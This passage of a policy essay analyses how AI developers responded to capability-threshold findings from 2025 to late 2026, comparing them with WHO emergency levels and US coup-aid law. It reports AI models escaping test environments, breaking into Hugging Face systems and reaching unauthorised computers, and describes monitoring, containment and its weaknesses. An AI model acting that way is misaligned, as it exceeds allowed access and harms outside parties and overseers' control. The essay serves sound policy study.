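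In June 2024, WHO's member countries added a level above the existing international emergency. The director-general can now declare a more serious "pandemic emergency". This change doesn't test what happens when a decision-maker gains a milder option. It could eventually test the effect that Kelman and colleagues found, because the ordinary emergency is now the middle option and may look less drastic. The amended rules took effect only in September 2025, and international emergencies are rare, so a useful comparison will take many years.

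The stakes of a declaration are also quite different from those of a halt. WHO's emergency recommendations aren't binding, and much of the harm from a declaration comes from other governments restricting travel and trade with the affected country, which WHO can't control. The committee's request shows that experienced advisers felt constrained by having only two options, but not that a third would have led them to act sooner.

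### Coups that the United States did not call coups

US law on military coups is a closer parallel, because the government that decides whether a coup took place also bears some of the consequences. In 1984, Congress restricted aid to El Salvador in the event of a coup, and it extended the rule to all countries the next year, according to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État*. The current version, Section 7008, cuts off several kinds of aid to a government if the military overthrew the country's elected leader or played a decisive role in the overthrow. In practice, it mainly stops military assistance. The restriction stays in force until an elected government takes office.

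The law sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has occurred, and successive administrations have used this freedom. In Egypt in 2013, the military removed an elected president, suspended the constitution and installed an interim leader. The State Department never issued a determination either way. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) gives several other examples. In Honduras in 2009, soldiers arrested the president and forced him into exile. The department called this a coup d'état but not a "military coup", the phrase in the law at the time. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in 2010, the department noted that he had extended his own rule, which suggested he was no longer duly elected.

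In both Honduras and Niger, the United States suspended aid anyway. It got much the same result as the law would have required but could restart programmes when it chose. EPA's project on acrylonitrile was a similar workaround. When the only official response is too rigid, decision-makers may take milder action outside the rules without making the formal finding. In the cost model, a developer with a halt-only framework could likewise add monitoring without declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

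Congress added a formal middle option for fiscal year 2023, which lets the secretary of state waive the restriction for individual programmes if this serves US national security. Congress wanted to "improve consistency and transparency" in how administrations applied the law, which is close to the reasoning behind the honest-declaration view.

An early test came in July 2023, when soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger. The country was an important partner against terrorism, and the United States had spent more than $100 million building a base there. Senior US officials condemned the takeover without calling it a coup. Lawfare attributed their caution mostly to the aid law, although it noted that using the word "coup" doesn't itself trigger the restriction. In October, the administration formally applied the law to Niger and to Gabon, where the military had also seized power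 that summer.

So the waiver didn't bring a prompt finding. Officials may also have waited because they were pressing for Bazoum's release and would have lost some leverage by carrying out the threat to cut aid. A developer might likewise delay a declaration for tactical reasons that a milder response option wouldn't remove.

It's also unclear whether coup findings became more frequent. The United States applied the law to Niger and Gabon after Congress created the waiver. But before the waiver existed, it had already applied the law to Mali in 2020, Burma and Guinea in 2021, and Burkina Faso in 2022, though not to Chad in 2021. The United States seems to have become more willing to recognise coups even before the law changed, perhaps because several happened in quick succession, and two later cases are too few to show a further change.

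The waiver hasn't eliminated the severe response either. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to provide maritime security assistance to Gabon. The rest of the restriction stayed in force there until after elections in 2025, and Niger remained under it in September 2025. This mildly supports the honest-declaration view, since officials made an exception for one programme and kept the general rule. They must also certify a national security interest to Congress for each waiver, which creates a record of when they use the milder option.

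A government that cuts off aid after a coup can lose a military partner, much as a developer that halts can lose sales, and each decides for itself whether it has to act. The coup cases are therefore more like a developer's decision than jury verdicts or pollution listings are. They also show that clear facts don't always lead to a finding. Soldiers openly removed Egypt's elected president, yet the State Department did not say whether this was a coup. A developer's evidence is usually more ambiguous and mostly private, so it would find silence easier to defend. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider setting a deadline for the finding or giving independent third parties a role in it. Unlike a waiver, either change would directly address a decision-maker's failure to decide.

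## Which responses developers chose after threshold findings

AI developers have now published enough findings about their own models to compare with the two views of graduated response options. Between January 2025 and early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced nine relevant cases. In most, the developer declared that a model had crossed, or might have crossed, a capability threshold. In the rest, it took precautions without declaring either. No case led to a halt, and the developer usually added safeguards and released the model.

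Each developer's finding for a given threshold counts once, when it is first reported. OpenAI has treated many models as High in biology, for example, but only the first counts. An official early warning counts even if the developer concluded that the model was still below the threshold. If a developer first said that it couldn't rule out a crossing and later confirmed one, the two reports count as one case.

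The count excludes withdrawals and delays that a government ordered or requested, because they are weak evidence of what the developer would have chosen. For example, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in mid-2026 because the US government had asked it to. The count also excludes delays caused by poor performance or infrastructure problems. Developers sometimes report findings deep inside long technical documents, so nine is probably a minimum.

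### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would have ASL-3 safeguards, though it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 standard, which relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights only against opportunistic thieves.

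Anthropic had started preparing for the stronger standard before any model required it. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the standard, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. When Anthropic was later unsure whether Opus 4 needed it, the company could therefore apply the standard with little or no delay to the release.

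The safeguards against misuse were narrow. Separate AI systems called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. If someone found a new way around them, Anthropic could generate artificial examples of it and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic described the extra computation as moderate.

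Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out through a slow connection, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing.

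Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet, in what it called a minor revision. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a hostile government, from the threats the company had to guard against. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

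The change is defensible because the ASL-3 standard was mainly about outside attackers who don't work for a state, and stopping an expert who already has authorised access is very hard. But the timing matters, because Anthropic's pause commitment at that level depended on security. If the company had kept the broader standard and failed to meet it, it would have had to adopt interim measures, and possibly pause. A developer can avoid a severe response by choosing a milder one or by redefining the standard that the milder one has to meet.

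Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to Karnofsky, the evidence still hadn't settled the question more than nine months later.

If a halt had been the only permitted response to that doubt, Anthropic would have had to keep the model off the market for at least nine months, with no clear prospect of resolving it. It's hard to imagine a company choosing that over deciding that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. This case is the strongest example for the honest-declaration view before August 2026, although it relies on a guess about what Anthropic would have done.

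### OpenAI's High findings in biology and cybersecurity

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its o3 and o4-mini models were below the High threshold in all three areas of its framework. In June, it warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It made its first High finding on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for users.

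OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported mixed evidence. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. On questions about fixing laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other OpenAI model tested but below the median expert. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

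OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, the threshold at which a model can meaningfully help a novice, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached it. It could therefore have defended a finding that the model was below the threshold. Its main reason for choosing High was that earlier models had already been close. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," it wrote, but together such increases could take a model over the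 threshold.

OpenAI noticed almost exactly the danger that Painter described as frog-boiling. It judged the model by the total change from its earlier models, not just the most recent change. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

OpenAI made its first High finding in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out three tests, each linked to a skill that past attacks required. Passing all three was necessary for a High finding but not sufficient.

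| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | 53% of scenarios | 80% of scenarios |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had placed the older model below High, and the company later explained that the model lacked the required consistency. On the test that OpenAI linked to consistency, the two models were only three percentage points apart, or about three attempts out of 102 (34 tasks run three times each). The finding didn't depend on those three attempts alone, because the new model was also much better on the simulated networks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios. Still, the consistency results show how close a model can be to the threshold when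 its developer reports that it is below.

Outside tests by the security company Irregular were less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it was slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a less cautious description than the one in the company's own document.

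OpenAI responded by monitoring users and restricting some of them. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and used an automated system to look for dangerous patterns across each user's activity. It could also send some risky requests to a weaker model. Anyone who logged in had the advanced abilities by default, but people who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Customers therefore gave up fairly little, and OpenAI kept selling the model.

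High classifications then became routine. In March, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By July, it was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The off-ramp view predicts this habituation. But the safeguards also became routine, and OpenAI wrote that it strengthened them with each launch. Selling a High model with safeguards is safer than selling one without them, but it may still not be safe enough.

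### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level so that it knows when a model could reach the full level before the next assessment. By August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the full level, but it added mitigations and tested more often.

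On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported a more serious warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes how the model gave useful help at some stages of some routes to causing harm. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the full threshold. It released Deep Think anyway, with usage monitoring, limits on abusive accounts, and measures to stop dangerous answers. Its existing security already met the level its framework recommended for this threshold, so the precaution required no new security work.

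In November, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think was at the full level, but that later analysis confirmed it wasn't. This is the only uncertain declaration from before August 2026 that the developer later resolved. The result was in the company's favour, and it kept precautionary mitigations on the next model.

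However, Google DeepMind had changed its definition of the threshold between the warning and the report. The old threshold concerned a model that could help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns whether help to people with low or medium resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Under the new approach, Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off the alert, though it scored better than Deep Think on one group of biology tests and about the same on virology troubleshooting.

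Google DeepMind says the new approach reflects real-world harm more accurately, and it had some new evidence, including early results from a laboratory trial with novices. The change may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can no longer tell how much of the drop from "cannot rule out" to "no alert" came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

The cyber alert has lasted longer. Deep Think solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's main cyber test, and about three months later Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. By then the company had added a harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had set off the alert but had not reached the full level, the same result as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes, reports a further increase in cyber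 abilities and the same conclusion.

This is a little like the EPA's notices of intent, which let the agency express concern about a chemical without triggering its deadlines. An alert can similarly stay in force from one model to the next without ever becoming a declaration. Unlike the EPA's notices, though, an alert at Google DeepMind brings safeguards. The harder challenges are also a legitimate reason for caution about the full level, since the old test may just be too easy for a model that has nearly exhausted it.

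An alert also changes less when a developer already has safeguards in place, and Google DeepMind normally applies some mitigations before models reach its thresholds. *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (Help Net Security, July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model for everyday work, came with enhanced safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse. A developer that would add the safeguards anyway loses little by announcing an alert, but the announcement also achieves less.

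### The threshold that Anthropic ruled out

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. If it had, the policy then in force would have required Anthropic to describe the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out the threshold with confidence.

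Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage here means that the model undermines the people or systems it works for. Anthropic said it didn't want to rely only on its subjective judgements about the threshold.

Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without declaring that the model had crossed it. This resembles the workaround in the coup cases, in which the United States suspended aid without making the formal finding. The practical result may have been nearly the same as if Anthropic had made that declaration, since readers got an account of the risk either way.

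The case fits the honest-declaration view less well than the others do. AI R&D-4 also required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2025, and Anthropic had already written a report close to the one required, so a declaration would have added little work. On the honest-declaration view, a company in that position should be quite willing to declare when in doubt. Anthropic had been willing to do so with Opus 4, but in this case it ruled the threshold out while acknowledging growing doubt.

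The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic's staff use it every day and can see whether it replaces junior researchers, which is easier to judge than whether it would help a terrorist. Another possibility is that declaring the threshold crossed would have had drawbacks beyond the required safeguards. Anthropic would have been telling the public that AI could do the work of its junior researchers, and drawing attention to the next threshold, AI R&D-5, for which it lacked adequate security.

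Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Under the new one, it must regularly produce Risk Reports, which are similar to the sabotage reports but do not depend on a threshold finding.

### The model that Anthropic withheld in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold a model from general release. This was probably the most expensive of the counted precautions taken before August 2026, because holding a model back costs a company sales. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, so its policy was less binding than before when it made this decision.

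Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up revenue from at least one model without having firmly promised to do so. This counts against the view that only a firm promise can make a developer give up revenue. In the cost model, a developer acts when the harm it counts is large enough, whether or not its framework requires it to.

But unlike a halt, withholding a model from the public doesn't by itself stop the developer from training it further or using it internally. On the off-ramp view, a withheld release is the response most likely to replace a halt, because it looks like a serious sacrifice and lets research continue. The decision itself doesn't show whether Anthropic would otherwise have stopped training.

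### The nine cases together

The table lists the cases by date. The two from August 2026 onwards are there for comparison.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding | Main response | Did anything stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons | "not yet determined" | ASL-3 safeguards; released | No |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | High safeguards; released | No |
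| By 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Early warning; full level not reached | Mitigations and more frequent tests | No |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons, Uplift Level 1 | Early warning; later described as "could not rule out" | Extra mitigations; released | No |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | Monitoring and identity checks; released | No |
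| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | Sabotage risk report | No |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, withheld model | No declaration counted | Release decision | Withheld from general release | General release |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out"; confirmed on 1 September | Tighter security, delayed release, partial pause | Some internal activities |
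| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, based partly on expected future models | Automated research | Crossed | Further reports promised | Nothing announced with the finding |

The most disruptive response the developer announced was added safeguards in five of the nine cases, a report in two, a withheld release in one and a partial pause in one. None of the developers announced a halt. Six of the nine cases were threshold declarations, counting Deep Think. In the four declarations before August 2026, the developer had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, so all four responses were precautionary.

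### What each view predicts

As the off-ramp view predicts, developers largely chose responses near the mild end of the available options and kept choosing them as their models improved. Before August 2026, no developer in the table stopped training over a threshold finding. OpenAI's High safeguards and Google DeepMind's cyber alert both carried over from one model to the next as the models became more capable.

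But these results are also what one would expect if no developer would have halted anyway. OpenAI's framework doesn't call for a halt at High. Anthropic's called for a pause at ASL-3 only if security fell short, and Anthropic said it had the required security when it released Opus 4. Showing that a milder response replaced a halt would require a case where a developer lacked the safeguards and might realistically have stopped. None of the declarations before August 2026 clearly meets both conditions.

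The honest-declaration view predicts that developers will make declarations on uncertain evidence when the response isn't too disruptive. The four early declarations fit this prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each have argued that their models were below the threshold and accepted some inconvenience by not doing so. The view also predicts fewer declarations at thresholds with more disruptive responses. The table shows no declarations before August 2026 at OpenAI's Critical level or at Anthropic's two thresholds above ASL-3. This is consistent with the pressure Karnofsky described, but higher thresholds also require more dangerous models, so there would have been fewer declarations there even if every developer had been honest. OpenAI's later finding on Astra is evidence against a strict version of the view, because the company declared a level at which its framework called for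 a halt.

Each of the four early declarations came with the release of a model, when the safeguards were ready. OpenAI described its cybersecurity safeguards as the product of "an intensive, months-long" effort, and Anthropic had also prepared in advance. The developers may have planned well and finished just in time. A less flattering explanation is that they found it easier to admit that a model might be dangerous once they had safeguards for it, and judged slightly earlier models more leniently. If so, practical safeguards do make declarations more honest, but only after the developer has built them, and any earlier threshold crossing would go unreported.

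Nobody outside the companies can check whether developers declared every threshold crossing, because the table lists only declared ones. The six declarations could cover every crossing or, if there were 30, only a fifth of them. GPT-5.2-Codex's result was close enough to the threshold that an undeclared crossing is possible, but it isn't evidence that one occurred.

The count is also weak evidence about *q*, the chance that a declaration leads to a halt. If *q* were 25%, the break-even point in the earlier example, six declarations would still produce no halts about 18% of the time. That figure assumes the declarations are independent, but three came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, so the same few executives and policies account for all of them. The two latest declarations are also recent enough that a halt could still follow.

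None of these developers had a framework in which a halt was the only response, so there is no comparison that would settle whether graduated options make a halt less likely.

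## The slowdowns and pauses of August to November 2026

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt only at the Critical level, and until August 2026 the company had never found a model that might have reached that level. Over the next four months, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. Accidents and voluntary decisions caused more of this stopping than thresholds did.

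### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, over a few days in early August. On the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. A model has Critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

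OpenAI responded with stricter security requirements and paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet them. Work on Astra that met the requirements could continue. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

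OpenAI was also still dealing with an accident from July, when other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided whether each piece of work was safe to resume.

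On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff checked the safeguards on smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

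The new monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, included a small stopping rule. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas in decisions about whole models, the people who want to stop usually have to show that something is.

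On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, it found and exploited new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

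At the same time, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra after planning to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

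These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and set the pass mark. It based the second test on the Hugging Face accident, so the test is better at checking whether Astra would repeat that accident than whether it would do something new. Astra also failed to refuse about one in 12 requests in the first test. OpenAI had other layers of protection to catch those, but outsiders had to take its word that the layers together were strong enough.

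### Whether the framework required a halt

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Whether OpenAI broke this commitment depends on when the duty to halt began and what counts as specifying safeguards.

The duty could have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, or on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it was. The framework gives some support to the later date, because it lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for a deep dive when results are unclear. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. It would be odd for doubt to trigger the safeguards at High but not the halt at Critical, the more dangerous level.

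By 7 August, OpenAI had written down enough about its safeguards to determine which of its Astra activities met the new security requirements. But those requirements mostly covered security and monitoring inside the company. On 1 September, it said publicly that safeguards for a Critical model had to stop malicious users from carrying out severe attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself.

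| When the duty to halt began | If the requirements of 7 August were enough | If only the fuller standard of 1 September was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | No halt, or a very short one | A halt of up to 25 days |
| 1 September | No halt | No halt |

Only one of the four combinations requires a halt of any length. Even under that one, OpenAI could reply that it had specified the fuller standard internally before publishing it, since the clause requires it to specify the safeguards and doesn't mention publishing them. The text therefore allows the partial pause.

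It also fits another part of the framework better than it fits the halt clause. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, and pausing only the work that lacked them is a natural way to keep that commitment. If that was the company's reasoning, the safeguards requirement led to the pause and the halt clause had almost no effect.

Still, the partial pause was milder than many readers would have expected. Fortune described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause a model's development once it reached Critical, while Axios described the requirement as slowing development. The word in the framework is "halt". A promise that two news outlets can summarise so differently gives a developer a lot of freedom when it has to act, and OpenAI used that freedom to continue some of the work.

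The order of events also helped. OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. By the time it made the designation, it had put the new requirements in place and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI controls both when it makes the designation and when it considers the safeguards specified, so it can make sure that the safeguards come first.

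It is also hard to tell how much of the stopping was a response to the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face accident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it said the pause in reinforcement learning had followed the accident. OpenAI's posts from those weeks do not give the dates of the pause. If it began before 6 August, the Astra finding can't have caused it. The only stops that clearly resulted from the finding are the pause on insecure Astra work and the delay to the model's release.

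### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, 11 days after it said that Astra might be Critical. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, so the timing suggests that it was late rather than trying to escape a rule that was starting to constrain it. It also had a good reason to make changes, because the Hugging Face accident happened during testing and the framework was mostly about released models.

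The new rules were still unfinished at the end of September. On the 28th, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices". It isn't clear whether that framework will be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI had used the old text both to designate Astra and to judge it ready for release.

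Under the guidelines, a developer would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power regulators rely on similar arguments. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and how to investigate cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions.

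If OpenAI adopted this as a firm rule, it could be stricter than the halt clause. Staff who couldn't make the argument would have to stop the run whether or not the model had crossed a threshold, so they would gain nothing by finding that it had fallen just short. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and it hasn't settled who would decide whether an argument was good enough. A developer that approves its own safety cases could judge them leniently, just as it could its own threshold findings.

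There is also some doubt about who will apply the new rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even a reorganisation would matter somewhat, because the framework relies heavily on the judgement of the people who interpret it.

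### OpenAI's second stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment that should have prevented it. Five days later, the company announced that it had stopped training its latest generation of models, testing them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running normally, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today).

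OpenAI considered this accident less serious than the earlier ones. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff reviewers received it three minutes later. The company still decided not to restart the training run in which the accident happened, but to begin a new one with more work on alignment. It did not rule out further temporary pauses as its models improved.

OpenAI had resumed frontier training by 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had built training environments with no internet connection and set its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found several new ways through the containment. This is some evidence that the testing was effective, but it also suggests that OpenAI's earlier containment had weaknesses.

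This was the closest that either company came to a halt. OpenAI stopped training its unfinished models, which had no deployment to stop. It kept selling its released models, so the company as a whole paused only part of its work. Abandoning one run went further than a halt, because it left nothing to resume.

The September accident also casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion in August. It had restarted its large run on the basis that the new security requirements were in place, and another model got out 23 days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote that the upgrades after the Hugging Face accident were insufficient. In the cost model, OpenAI overestimated *r*, the share of the harm that its safeguards remove. The mistake seems to have done little damage this time, partly because the monitoring worked, but OpenAI could not have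 known in advance that the first failure would be small.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic at first saw no need to pause. The day after OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require one. This is a reasonable argument for an intermediate response, because if monitoring and restrictions already stop a model from doing harm, a pause sacrifices a great deal for little added safety.

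Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training, switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. According to 北京商报, Anthropic also paused non-essential training and froze the configuration of some training environments.

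The accidents behind this had happened during outside evaluations, when Claude models reached real computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic found three cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

The models in these tests were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic could therefore say that its August argument still held, since the safeguards hadn't failed. But an argument that a pause is unnecessary as long as the safeguards are on doesn't cover these tests. The whole framework depends on such tests, because a developer has to switch the safeguards off to find out what its model can do at its most dangerous.

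Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' temporary changes of pace "a good first step". He told Fortune (2026) that frontier AI development needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that events since the summer had convinced him that safeguards could not keep up unless developers improved their models more slowly. He proposed slowing down, not stopping, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". By then, several companies were calling this "pacing".

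### The delay that Anthropic chose

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation, and it wanted the time mainly to improve both. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had acted "proactively", and not because of an accident or a credible concern that one had happened.

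Amodei might extend the six-week delay of Anthropic's latest frontier model if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Existing models stayed on sale.

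Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by at most six to 12 months, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and the price rose on the news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, because it can move for many reasons. Shareholders may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that six weeks would make no real difference. The rise gives no support to the claim, which developers have sometimes implied, that a short pause is ruinous. It is little guide to the effects of a pause of a year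 or more.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably lead someone inside to speak out. That is a deterrent, but it depends on an employee being willing to take the risk. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the essay also described moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety, which would be an odd thing to do for show.

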